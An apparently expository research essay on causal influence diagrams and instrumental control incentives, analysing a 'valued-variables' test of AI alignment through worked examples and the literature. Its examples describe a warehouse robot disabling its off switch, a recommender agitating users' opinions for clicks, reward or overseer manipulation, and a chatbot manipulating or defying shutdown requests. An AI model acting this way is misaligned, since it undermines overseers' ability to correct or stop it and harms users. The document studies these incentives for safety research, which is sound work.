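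### Incentives of the recommender

The fuller diagram of the recommender also includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of the user. Suppose the original opinions determine whether a user is persuadable, but the model is useless because it records everyone as unpersuadable. The system then shows everyone political posts and averages 5.5 clicks, as before.

| Variable | Average clicks if the system controlled it | Value of control | Average clicks if it were as apolitical posts would leave it | ICI |
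|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Model of the user | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Influenced opinions | 9 | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Clicks | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |

The system would gain if all its users were persuadable from the start, or if its model were accurate. But it chooses the posts after both are fixed, so it has no ICI on either. (If it served the same users the next day, today's influenced opinions would become tomorrow's original opinions. "How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn" covers decisions over time.) If the system could control influenced opinions, it would agitate everyone and show them apolitical posts, earning 9 clicks per user.

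Carey and colleagues connect this result to a concern that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised about social media. Russell argues that a system that learns from rewards changes the state of the world to get more reward. For a recommender, he argues, this means changing users' minds so that they become more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest that strong emotions could have this effect, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

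The ICI exists only because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. Carey and colleagues think designers can do little about the first effect, so they propose changing the objective, for example by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones (see "Designing objectives that remove unwanted incentives").

### Instrumental goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. These aims are called convergent instrumental goals, and common examples are acquiring computing resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further. Carey notes that the concept had no formal definition, and presents the instrumental control incentive (ICI) as an attempt to formalise the idea that an agent has an incentive to "try" to influence something.

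Suppose a warehouse robot sorts 100 parcels on days when it is running and none on days when it is off. An overseer switches it off on one day in ten, unless the robot disables its off switch, which it can do without sorting fewer parcels. If the robot's utility is the number of parcels sorted, its optimal policy is to disable the switch and sort 100 parcels a day. If it ran only as often as it would have with a working switch, it would average 90. So there is an ICI on whether the robot is running, and this effect adds 10 parcels a day.

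Other AI safety concerns have the same structure. Russell has also suggested that an advanced system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward, which Everitt and colleagues interpret as an ICI on the objective function or on the overseer's behaviour. Carey raises the concern that a system might make self-fulfilling predictions. In the grade example, the predictor would always be right if all students got the same grade, so control over grades is worth 0.20 to it. It has no ICI on grades, because its predictions don't affect them. But if the university told students their predicted grades and some of those with low predictions gave up, the diagram would have a path from the prediction through the grade to accuracy, and would admit an ICI.

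An ICI differs slightly from an instrumental goal because it concerns one utility function in one environment, whereas convergence is a claim about many different goals. To argue that avoiding shutdown is convergent, one would have to repeat the analysis for many tasks. Most of them would presumably include a path from the off switch, through whether the robot is running, to the completed task, but the definition of an ICI doesn't establish this.

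The concept is also broader than an instrumental goal in that it applies to the agent's final goal. For example, there is an ICI on clicks even though clicks are the recommender's final goal.

An ICI also depends on what would happen in the model, whether or not the agent is aware of it, whereas people usually think of a goal as something the agent has in mind. The formal definitions of intention use the agent's own beliefs (see "What an agent intends"). If every optimal policy changes a variable that has no effect on utility, the change is a side effect and there is no ICI (see "Harm to what the principal values without any incentive").

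### How often an admitted incentive is present

If a correct graph has no directed path from the decision through X to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X. If there is such a path, the incentive may exist, but the graph alone doesn't establish that it does.

The soundness proof for the ICI criterion works for any policy, so the negative result means that even a badly trained agent can't gain or lose utility through X. The result for value of control is weaker in this respect, because a poor policy might respond to the newspaper, and the agent's utility could then change with the newspaper's arrival.

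However, ruling out an incentive on one variable may not rule out the behaviour the designer worries about. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a recommender's utility is the number of comments, and heated arguments produce comments. The system then has an ICI on how heated the arguments become. If the posts that start arguments also agitate users, the system may choose the same posts as a system with an incentive to agitate users, even if agitated users comment no more than calm ones.

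A path is weaker evidence, since it shows only that control could be valuable. In the grade example, the diagram admits value of control for race and for the high school. With that example's numbers, though, controlling either is worth nothing, because the predictor is correct for 80% of students from each school.

Nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. Carey calls this an open question and suggests that a proof might resemble Meek's 1995 result on d-separation, which showed that variables are dependent in almost every model whose graph allows it.

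The recommender example shows why this might work for ICIs. The effect through opinion is the share of persuadable users times the number of clicks that agitation adds, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. It is zero only if one of those numbers is zero. If someone drew both numbers at random from a continuous range, the ICI would be present with probability 1.

Even if this held for every graph, it might not help a designer much. Designers don't choose systems at random, and they may deliberately set an effect to zero. The result would also cover incentives too small to matter. If one user in a thousand were persuadable and agitation added a hundredth of a click, the ICI would be worth one hundred-thousandth of a click per user.

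The same argument doesn't work for value of information or response incentives, because they can be absent across a range of parameter values. Suppose the recommender can see which users are persuadable, but agitation adds less than one click. Apolitical posts then get more clicks from every user, so knowing who is persuadable doesn't help the recommender, and it has no response incentive on persuadability, although the graph admits one. This is true whether agitation adds a tenth of a click or nine tenths, so the incentive's absence doesn't depend on an exact coincidence.

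## From incentives to a test of alignment

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) depends only on the agent's own utility, U_A. To judge whether the agent serves its principal, the analyst also has to bring in the principal's utility, U_P. A simple way to do this is to compare two lists:

1. The incentive list contains every variable on which the agent has an ICI.
2. The value list contains every variable that the principal values.
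3. The agent is aligned if everything on the incentive list is also on the value list.

This condition, called the valued-variables test, is I ⊆ V, where I is the incentive list and V is the value list.

The recommender's clicks come from two sources. Let M = 4 − D be the clicks that posts earn on their merits and A = 5 × O the clicks that come from agitation. The recommender's utility is M + A, while its designers' utility is M alone. The recommender shows political posts and averages 5.5 clicks.

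| Variable | Average clicks if it were as apolitical posts would leave it | ICI | Do the designers value it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | 3 | Yes | No |
| Clicks from agitation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Clicks on merit | 6.5 | Yes | Yes |

The system fails because the designers value only one of the three variables on the incentive list. If they rewarded it for M alone, M would be the only variable on the list and the system would pass. It would also show apolitical posts, which is what the designers would choose to show.

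The table leaves out total clicks, the system's utility node. Under the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a utility node can itself be under an ICI, so a strict count would require the principal to value the agent's score as well as whatever the score measures. Leaving the score out seems reasonable, but only if everything that feeds into it has its own node. Otherwise the test is too easy to pass. For example, if the boat-racing agent were modelled with a single arrow from steering to points, leaving out the points would make the incentive list empty, and the agent would pass. A fuller diagram would include the power-ups it collects, which its designers presumably don't care about.

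### What the literature claims

The test is a reconstruction of an idea that the work on incentives suggests. A short search of the literature found nobody who states the idea outright or rejects it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They treat the alignment of incentives as a problem in its own right, and by incentives they mean secondary objectives that an agent acquires in pursuit of its primary one. They write that having aligned incentives partly means avoiding behaviour such as tampering with the objective or disabling an off switch, but they don't specify what else it involves. The valued-variables test offers one answer, at least for incentives to influence things: an agent should have them only for things its principal values.

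Most published work makes a weaker, negative claim. The designer names certain variables and asks that the agent have no ICI on them. Everitt and colleagues do this for the opinions of the recommender's users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does it for "delicate" parts of the world, using causal influence diagrams to find incentives to control them. Everitt and colleagues use the analysis in their 2019 paper to find which points of influence need extra protection.

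The two approaches differ most in how they treat variables that nobody has thought about. A designer with only a list of forbidden variables allows them, while the valued-variables test counts them against the agent because they are missing from the value list. The conclusions differ too. Removing a recommender's incentive to change opinions closes off one route to harm, but none of these papers infers from this that the recommender is aligned.

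### The argument for the test

Someone who accepts the test presumably reasons as follows:

Premise 1: An optimal agent changes the world only where this serves its utility.

Premise 2: ICIs identify all such places.

Premise 3: If the principal values all of them, the agent is pursuing what the principal cares about.

The first two premises imply that everything the agent changes is on the incentive list. If the agent passes the test, the principal values everything the agent changes, so the agent is aligned by Premise 3.

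Premise 1 assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants and understands its situation. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, say that a diagram describes an agent that "knows" the set-up it faces, because its designers built it for that set-up or trained it there beforehand. They acknowledge that the approach is less useful for problems caused by limited rationality or by inputs an adversary chose to confuse the system.

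The premise also assumes that the system acts on U_A, which it can do without receiving any reward while it runs. Designers often fix a system's policy after training, and Everitt and colleagues argue that such a system still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward, so its incentives still predict its behaviour. They call utility in such cases "a kind of fiction", which is acceptable as long as it predicts well. But training may not produce the objective that the designers specified. Kenton and colleagues discuss the possibility that a trained model has its own objective, which differs from the training objective in unfamiliar conditions. The analyst would then be listing incentives for the wrong utility function.

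Finally, the word "only" in Premise 1 rules out side effects (see "Harm to what the principal values without any incentive").

Premise 2 requires the incentive list to be complete, but the list may include extra items. The soundness proof for the path criterion supports this premise. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also supports it, arguing that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility and lies downstream of the agent's decision.

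An analyst who works with numbers instead of paths has to check sets of variables as well as single ones. Otherwise, the list will miss variables that can substitute for each other, such as the users' anger and anxiety.

The premise also assumes that the diagram is correct and includes everything relevant. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, treats the rule for calculating rewards as fixed. Everitt and colleagues point out that a physical system calculates the reward and that the agent may be able to modify that system. The incentive to do so appears only in a diagram with a node for the reward rule. ("How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn" discusses how drawing the same situation differently affects Premise 2.) A list also holds for only one environment. As Carey and colleagues note, aeroplanes and helicopters have different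 safe altitudes, so the same goal can create different incentives in different settings.

Premise 3 assumes, first, that there is a definite value list. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the target of alignment should be an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes what people instruct, what they reveal through their choices, what they would prefer if well informed, and what is good for them. These can give different lists. The recommender's designers put no value on users' opinions, but if the users were the principal, their peace of mind would presumably be on the list.

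More importantly, the premise assumes that caring about the same variables amounts to wanting the same things (see "Direction and strength of influence"). It also allows the agent to ignore some of what the principal values. The test doesn't check whether everything on the value list is on the incentive list, so an agent that can't influence anything passes automatically. Allowing such omissions is a substantial assumption, given that *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an incompletely defined objective as a standard source of misalignment.

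### Two readings of "values"

So far, the word "values" has had two meanings. In the narrow sense, the principal values X for its own sake, meaning that X enters U_P directly. In the broad sense, the principal values any X that causes U_P, including things valued only as means. If the analyst adds U_P to the diagram as a node, the narrow value list contains the variables with an arrow into U_P, and the broad list contains every variable with a directed path to it.

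The choice matters even in a chain of three nodes, decision → tool → result. Suppose a robot decides whether to sharpen a saw before cutting planks. It cuts 20 planks with a sharp saw and 8 with a blunt one, and both the robot and its principal care only about the number of planks. The robot sharpens the saw. If the saw had stayed blunt anyway, the robot would have cut 8 planks instead of 20, so there is an ICI on the saw as well as on the planks.

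On the narrow reading, the value list contains only the planks. The saw isn't on it, so the robot fails, although it is doing exactly what its principal would want. On the broad reading, the saw is on the list too and the robot passes. The narrow reading counts every instrumental goal against the agent unless the principal happens to prize the same thing for its own sake. It therefore can't serve as a definition of misalignment, since even an agent that shares its principal's utility function can fail. ("Incentives that remain when agent and principal share a utility function" looks at such agents more generally.)

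The broad reading avoids this problem but is much more lenient than it looks. Any variable X on the incentive list, as read from the graph, lies on a path from the decision to U_A, and that path reaches U_A through some direct input Y. X is either Y itself or a cause of Y, so if Y is a cause of U_P, X is too. The analyst therefore needs to check only the direct inputs to U_A that the agent can affect. If the principal values all of those, the agent passes the test regardless of the means it uses.

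The warehouse robot described earlier disabled its off switch so that it could sort parcels every day. Suppose the principal wants parcels sorted but also wants to avoid damage, which is why the overseer sometimes switches the robot off. The robot passes on the broad reading because the only direct input to its utility is the number of parcels sorted, which the principal values. Yet disabling an off switch is one of Kenton and colleagues' own examples of a badly aligned incentive. The narrow reading flags this robot, but it also flags the one with the saw.

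Neither reading therefore distinguishes an acceptable means, such as sharpening a saw, from an unacceptable one, such as disabling an off switch. A principal could list the acceptable means by hand, but the list would rest on the principal's judgement rather than on the diagram. The narrow reading is probably more useful for listing things to inspect, and the broad one for judging the agent's final goals.

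### Why the test is attractive

The graphical form of the test requires very little information. The analyst replaces the incentive list with every variable on a directed path from the decision to U_A, which can be found from the graph without knowing any functions or probabilities. The principal has to say which things matter, but not how to weigh them against each other.

An incentive list read from the graph can be wrong only by being too long, so if the value list is correct, a pass holds for every model with that graph. A value list that is too long, however, could pass an agent that should fail. This can happen when an analyst reads both lists from the graph, because a path from X to U_P shows only that X might matter to the principal. It is safer for the principal to confirm the value list directly.

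Carey describes graphical criteria as ideal when experts know what affects what but don't know the exact relationships. Experts who know less than that can't draw the diagram, while those with abundant experimental data might calculate the safety properties they care about directly, without it. Designers of AI systems may often be in the intermediate position because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, many of the causal relationships follow from the designers' own choices.

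This also means designers can apply the test before they train anything. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a system that predicts share prices. Suppose its designers score it against past prices. Its predictions can't change those prices, so no path runs from the prediction through the price to the score. Now suppose they score it against next week's price, and traders act on its predictions. If the system predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, the prediction may bankrupt the company and the system will get the top score. The company's fortunes are now on the incentive list. On the narrow reading, the system fails the test unless its principal cares about the company for its own sake. The designers can work this out from a sketch of the plan, without knowing how much traders will trust the predictions.

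Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw a related distinction between auditing a finished model and auditing a training procedure. To audit a finished model for fairness, one chooses a fairness measure and calculates it for that model. A training procedure may not have produced a model yet, so they ask whether every optimal policy would be unfair, which a diagram can sometimes rule out. The definition of an ICI also covers every optimal policy, so the valued-variables test can assess a training procedure in the same way, provided that training produces a near-optimal policy for the specified objective.

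Other definitions of alignment require more. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) defines an agent as aligned with a human if the two have the same preferences, so the analyst has to compare both sets of preferences in full. Kenton and colleagues' definition of behaviour alignment requires the agent to behave in accordance with what a human wants, which nobody can check by observation until the system exists.

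## Direction and strength of influence

An agent can pass the valued-variables test while working directly against its principal. Suppose a robot decides each night whether to lock a warehouse. D is 1 if it locks the door and 0 if it doesn't, and X = D records whether the warehouse is locked. The principal wants it locked and the robot's objective rewards the opposite:

U_P = X

U_A = −X

The robot leaves the door open and gets a utility of 0. If the warehouse were locked despite this decision, the robot's utility would be −1, so it has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X. The principal values X for its own sake, so the robot passes the test on both the narrow and the broad reading of "values", even though the principal gets 0, the worst available result.

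A perfect servant with U_A = X would lock the door and give the principal a utility of 1. Its diagram is the same chain, D → X → U_A, and it also has an ICI on X, because its utility would fall from 1 to 0 if the door were open. Neither the graph nor the incentive list distinguishes the two robots.

The definition of an ICI uses ≠, so it treats an incentive to raise a variable the same as an incentive to lower it. Similarly, the value list records that the principal cares about the lock, but not which state the principal prefers. The two lists can therefore match even when the agent and the principal favor opposite states of the lock. This is a counterexample to Premise 3 of the argument for the test, which assumed that an agent is pursuing what its principal cares about if the principal values everything on the incentive list.

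### Obeying a command and defying it

Response incentives don't distinguish directions either. Carey models a chatbot whose user is equally likely to benefit (L = 1) or not benefit (L = 0) from talking to it. The user asks to continue when L = 1 and to stop when L = 0. The chatbot then either keeps talking (S = 1) or shuts down (S = 0), and the user's utility is S × (2L − 1). This equals 1 for a welcome conversation, −1 for an unwelcome one, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

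| Chatbot's policy | User's utility when L = 1 | User's utility when L = 0 | Average | Responds to the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Do the opposite | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Always keep talking | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The first policy is the only optimal one if the chatbot's utility equals the user's, and the second is the only optimal one if its utility is the negative of the user's. Under both policies, the decision changes whenever the request changes, so there is a response incentive on the request in both cases. A designer who checked only for a response incentive could end up with the defiant chatbot, which is worse for the user than one that ignores requests.

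In Carey's full version, the chatbot can also manipulate the user into making the opposite request. The user then loses 0.5 on average when the chatbot obeys, so responding correctly to a command doesn't help if the command is wrong. Carey proves that shutdown is safe under certain conditions on the system's obedience and caution and its overseer's vigilance. These conditions depend on the "precise response of one variable to another", which a response incentive does not specify.

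### Splitting effort between two valued variables

Getting the directions right isn't enough either. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between the quality of its work, Q, and the quantity, Y. It puts D units into quality and the rest into quantity:

Q = D

Y = 10 − D

U_P = 2Q + Y

U_A = Q + 2Y

The agent and the principal both want more quality and more quantity. They differ only in that the principal gives quality twice the weight of quantity, and the agent does the reverse.

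Substituting for Q and Y gives U_A = 20 − D and U_P = 10 + D. The agent therefore puts no effort into quality (D = 0), which gives it a utility of 20 and the principal a utility of 10, the lowest the principal can get from any division of the effort. The principal would have chosen D = 10, for a utility of 20.

The agent still passes the test. We can check for ICIs by comparing its choice with the alternative d = 10. If only quantity took the value it would have under d = 10, Y would be 0 and the agent's utility would fall from 20 to 0. If only quality did, Q would be 10 and the agent's utility would rise from 20 to 30. Both changes affect the agent's utility, so both variables are under an ICI, and the principal values both.

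The agent has an ICI on quality even though it has driven quality to its minimum, because its utility would differ if quality did. It would like higher quality, but each unit costs a unit of quantity, which it values more. (Definitions of intention treat the two variables differently, as "What an agent intends" explains.)

### Signs on the arrows

One possible repair is to mark each arrow with the direction of its effect. Michael Wellman developed this idea in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). An arrow gets a plus sign if raising the cause shifts the effect towards higher values, and a minus sign if it shifts the effect towards lower ones. This must hold for all values of the effect's other direct causes. If neither sign always applies, the arrow gets a question mark.

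Liu and Wellman, in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1998, online 2013), restate the definition formally. Let F(z | x, y) be the probability that the effect is at most z when the cause equals x and the other direct causes equal y. The arrow is positive if

F(z | x', y) ≤ F(z | x, y)

for every z, every y and every pair of values with x' ≥ x.

The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and the combined sign of parallel paths is the sum of their signs.

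| Signs | One after the other on a path | On parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and ? | ? | ? |

The multiplication rule is easiest to see for yes-or-no variables. In an early account, Wellman, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (online 2013), considers a chain A → B → C and calculates the probability of C with and without A. Subtracting one from the other gives

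Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)]

The first bracket has the sign of the arrow from A to B, and the second has the sign of the arrow from B to C, so the effect of A on C has the sign of their product.

The signs of the arrows are enough to identify the problem with the robot that leaves the warehouse open. The arrow from D to X is positive, the arrow from X to U_P is positive, and the arrow from X to U_A is negative, so D has a positive effect on the principal's utility and a negative effect on the agent's. *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1998) uses such signs to choose between two options. If the overall sign from the decision to utility is positive, the higher option is better, and if it is negative, the lower one is. A zero means the options are equally good, and a question mark means the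 signs don't determine which is better.

The chatbot example requires one more kind of sign, because talking helps some users and harms others, which makes its effect on the user's utility ambiguous. Renooij and van der Gaag resolve some cases like this with an additive synergy, which is positive if two variables do more good when they are both high or both low than when they differ. In their example, a doctor decides whether to remove a child's tonsils. The operation is worthwhile if the child has tonsillitis and harmful otherwise, so its overall sign is a question mark, but the synergy between operation and illness is positive. Once the doctor knows that the child has tonsillitis, the signs are enough to show that operating is better. Talking and the user's need for conversation have a positive synergy for a chatbot that shares the user's utility and a negative one for the defiant chatbot,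 so this sign distinguishes obedience from defiance.

Signs are less reliable when an agent must infer a cause from an effect, because the inference runs against the arrow. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, shows that a positive arrow stays positive when reversed if the variables have two values, but may not if they have more. Researchers had long assumed that it always does. In one example, a probe measures a temperature between 0 and 10. It is usually exact, but a rare fault makes it show a random reading between 5 and 10. A higher temperature makes higher readings more likely. Yet a reading of 4 guarantees that the temperature is 4, while a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that it is below 4. The chatbot's request has only two values, so its sign can be reversed safely. Control incentives avoid the problem because they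 follow the arrows forwards from the decision to utility.

In the effort example, however, the forward calculation is inconclusive. The arrow from D to Q is positive, the arrow from D to Y is negative, and both arrows into U_A are positive. The path through quality is therefore positive (+ × +) and the path through quantity is negative (− × +), so the sign of their sum is undetermined. The principal's diagram has the same signs, so an analyst who knew every sign still could not tell this agent from one that shared the principal's weights.

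Such conflicts are common. In Liu and Wellman's example, a flu shot makes flu less likely but causes some pain. Both flu and pain reduce wellbeing, so the shot's effect on wellbeing is positive through flu and negative through pain. Wellman acknowledges that signs are "not sufficient to resolve true tradeoffs", and an abstract he wrote for *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* describes a planner that makes decisions "up to tradeoffs".

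Signs can still narrow the choice. Wellman analyses a doctor who can test a patient for a disease and can treat it, where both the test and the treatment carry risks. There are eight possible strategies, counting every rule for acting on the test result. Signs alone rule out five of them, such as testing the patient and then treating regardless of the result. Numbers are needed to choose among the remaining three: doing nothing, treating without testing, and testing and then treating only if the result is positive.

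Researchers have tried to add as few numbers as possible. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (online 2013) extends the networks with finer detail, and one such extension separates strong influences from weak ones. These labels would settle the effort example, since quantity has the stronger influence on the agent's utility and quality has the stronger influence on the principal's, but somebody would have to compare the strengths before assigning the labels. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (online 2013) describes an algorithm that finds the variable where the conflicting influences meet and gives it a conditional sign. In the effort example, the sign would be plus if the influence through quality is stronger and minus if the influence through quantity is stronger, so somebody would still have to find out which is stronger.

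Liu and Wellman start from a network whose numbers are already known and eliminate one variable at a time until the sign becomes clear. On random networks of ten variables, this took, on average, roughly 70% to 85% as many eliminations as a full calculation. They also prove that resolving these tradeoffs is NP-hard, so there may be no quick way to find the sign in a large network even when all the numbers are known.

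### Signed indirect effects

A second repair keeps the numbers in the definition of an ICI. Instead of asking only whether utility would differ, the analyst records the difference with its sign:

E[U_A] − E[U_A with X as under d]

A positive result means that the agent's actual choice does better through X than the alternative d would. A negative result means it does worse through X and has to make up for this elsewhere. In the effort example, with d = 10, the difference is 20 − 0 = +20 for quantity and 20 − 30 = −10 for quality.

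These numbers describe the agent's situation much better than two unsigned incentives do. The agent gains quantity and gives up quality by its choice. An analyst who kept only variables with a positive difference on the incentive list would still pass the agent, because only quantity would remain and the principal values quantity.

A stricter repair calculates the same differences for the principal's utility, still under the agent's policy, and requires the signs to match.

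| | Actual utility | With quality as under d = 10 | Difference for quality | With quantity as under d = 10 | Difference for quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 30 | −10 | 0 | +20 |
| Principal | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0 | +10 |

Comparing signs detects the problem with the robot that leaves the warehouse open. Leaving it open instead of locking up changes the robot's utility by +1 and its principal's by −1. In the effort example, though, the signs match for both variables. The agent's choice raises both the agent's and the principal's utility through quantity and lowers both through quality, but it is still the worst choice for the principal.

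The sizes of the differences do show the conflict. The agent gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10, while the principal gains 10 and loses 20, for a net loss of 10. Adding the differences works here only because quality and quantity contribute separately to utility. Suppose instead that an agent's utility were Q × Y. It would then choose D = 5, for a utility of 25. If only quality changed to its value under d = 10, utility would be 50, a difference of 25 − 50 = −25. If only quantity changed to its value under d = 10, utility would be 0, a difference of 25 − 0 = +25. These differences sum to zero, even though choosing d = 10 would have lowered the agent's utility by 25. When variables interact like this, even correct values for the separate effects don't show whether a choice is good overall.

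### Rates of exchange

The signs don't show how much of one variable each party would give up for another. The agent would give up two units of quality for one of quantity, while the principal would give up two units of quantity for one of quality. The world also has a rate of exchange, which here is one to one because a unit of effort produces one unit of either quality or quantity.

To see how these rates interact, let each unit of effort produce k units of quality, so that Q = k × D, and keep everything else the same. Then:

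U_A = 20 + (k − 2) × D

U_P = 10 + (2k − 1) × D

The agent puts all its effort into quality if k is greater than 2, and the principal would want it to do so if k is greater than 1/2. They therefore disagree only when k is between 1/2 and 2, which includes the original example. If k is 3, the agent chooses D = 10, which is also best for the principal. The graph and all the signs are the same for all these values of k.

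An agent's weights can differ from its principal's as long as both lead to the same choice at the available trade-off rates. An agent that serves its principal well at one rate may therefore serve it badly at another. Predicting this requires the agent's weights, the principal's weights and the productivity of effort, none of which the graph contains.

A causal graph may contain some information about the form of a utility function. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes that the value of a variable should not depend on other variables except through its effects and its causes. For instance, if a headache pill is known to do nothing, its value should not depend on whether one has a headache. In the effort example, quality and quantity have no effects in common except utility. If the diagram omits no shared effects, Vassend's condition implies that the principal's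 utility is the sum of one term for quality and one for quantity. This would rule out a utility such as Q × Y, but it would not determine the weights. Someone would still have to obtain the separate terms from the principal and put them on a common scale.

This removes much of the test's appeal, which came partly from needing no weights. If the principal supplies the weights and the analyst knows the functions in the model, the analyst can calculate the principal's utility directly. It is 10 under the agent's policy and the best available is 20, so the analyst can tell without a list of incentives that the agent is misaligned. The incentives would then be useful mainly for finding where the loss comes from.

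### What structure is good for

The researchers who developed the incentive criteria acknowledge this limit. Everitt and colleagues call their focus on causal structure "both a strength and a weakness", the weakness being that it doesn't help to compare how strong different incentives are. Carey also concedes that the graphical criteria show only whether an incentive is present, and recommends that future work start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts first and then looking for applications.

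Their reply is that structure is often all that a system's designers know. This is a good defence of using the criteria to rule incentives out, but a much weaker one of the valued-variables test, which draws a positive conclusion from a match between two lists. The rates at which variables trade off against each other still matter to whether the agent serves its principal, even when the designers don't know them.

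Designers also tend to know more than the structure. In the effort example, they chose the weights of 1 and 2 when they wrote the agent's objective. If training produces an agent that pursues that objective, they can check the weights by asking the principal whether quantity matters twice as much as quality. They can do this before the system runs, even if they don't yet know how productive effort will be.

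### Why experiments may not reveal strength

Measuring the strength of an ICI requires the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}. In the effort example, an experimenter could measure it by leaving D at 0 and setting quality to 10 by some outside means. This works because the experimenter knows what quality would have been under the alternative decision. When people react differently to a decision, it may be impossible to know how any particular person would have reacted to the alternative.

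In a new version of the recommender, political posts still agitate the half of users who are persuadable, and apolitical posts still agitate nobody. Every user now clicks three times on political posts, whether calm or agitated, and calm users click four times on apolitical posts, so the system shows apolitical posts. Suppose researchers agitate users by some outside means before showing them apolitical posts, and find that half of these users click six times and the other half twice.

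The analyst measures the incentive on opinion by asking how many clicks apolitical posts would get if users had the opinions that political posts would have given them. Persuadable users would then be agitated and the rest calm, so the number of clicks depends on whether persuadable users are the ones who click more when agitated.

| Who clicks six times when agitated? | Average clicks with the opinions that political posts would have left | Actual average minus this |
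|---|---|---|
| Persuadable users | 5 | −1 |
| Unpersuadable users | 3 | +1 |
| Half of each group | 4 | 0 |

Every experiment that sets the posts, the opinions or both would give the same results under all three possibilities. Researchers must show political posts to see who is persuadable, but everyone who sees those posts clicks three times. To see who clicks more when agitated, they must show apolitical posts instead, and then they cannot see how anyone reacts to political ones. The data are therefore compatible with a positive incentive, a negative one or none.

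Showing each user both kinds of posts on different days wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers would have to assume that users' reactions don't depend on the day, and that seeing the first kind of post doesn't change how users react to the second. Measuring a personality trait that predicts both reactions might work better, but researchers would then have to assume that no other trait links the two.

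A structural causal model's noise terms are independent by definition, so the model assumes that whether users are persuadable is unrelated to how agitation affects their clicks. Under that assumption, the answer is 4 and there is no ICI. Without it, the experiments establish only that the answer lies between 3 and 5. Carey notes that such bounds are available for many cross-world quantities, and they may be enough when both ends of the range imply an effect with the same sign. Here the signs differ, because 3 and 5 are on opposite sides of 4.

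Carey argues that this problem matters little for graphical criteria, which can rule out an incentive without estimating any of these quantities. It arises once someone wants to know an incentive's strength. One might hope to get the numbers from the agent's own model of the world. Carey cites a result of Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned its causal structure. But the result concerns the effects of interventions. Cross-world quantities describe combinations of circumstances that can never occur, so there is less reason to expect an agent to have learned them. Carey concludes that anyone who wants to measure strength from realistic data will have to assume some form of independence or define incentives in a way that is easier to test. ("Inferring incentives and intentions from behaviour" describes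 some measures based on what agents do.)

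## What an agent intends

The agent in the effort example has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on both quantity and quality, although it maximizes quantity and puts no effort into quality. The list of incentives therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing quantity and accepting low quality as a side effect. People ordinarily draw this distinction by asking what somebody intends. A driver who goes out for groceries knows that the car will pollute the air, but doesn't make the trip in order to pollute. Causal definitions of intention are meant to pick out the influences that explain why an agent chose one action over another.

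*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a consensus definition of intention as an open problem, and reports that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems called the search for one the road to hell. Much of the earlier work in AI treats intention as a basic ingredient of an agent, alongside beliefs and desires. Causal accounts instead derive it from what the agent believes and what it maximizes. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there had been some formal progress on incentives, in contrast to intent. However, two causal definitions of intention already existed by then.

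### Trolley problems

The first of them came from psychology. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to explain how people judge others' intentions. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the person on the loop and stops. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop case. The usual explanation is that the agent there uses the person as a means of stopping the trolley.

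The 2015 model represents each case as an influence diagram and works in three steps:

1. Find the agent's optimal policy.
2. Find the best foreseen outcome, which is the outcome with the highest utility under that policy once each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability.
3. Look for the smallest sets of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. The agent intends the values that those nodes take in the best foreseen outcome.

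On the side track, the agent would throw the switch whether or not the diagram included the one person's death, so the death is a side effect. Without the nodes for the five people, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch. On the loop, the agent intends the trolley to hit the person, because the collision stops the trolley. The agent still doesn't intend the death, since a collision that the person survived would stop the trolley just as well.

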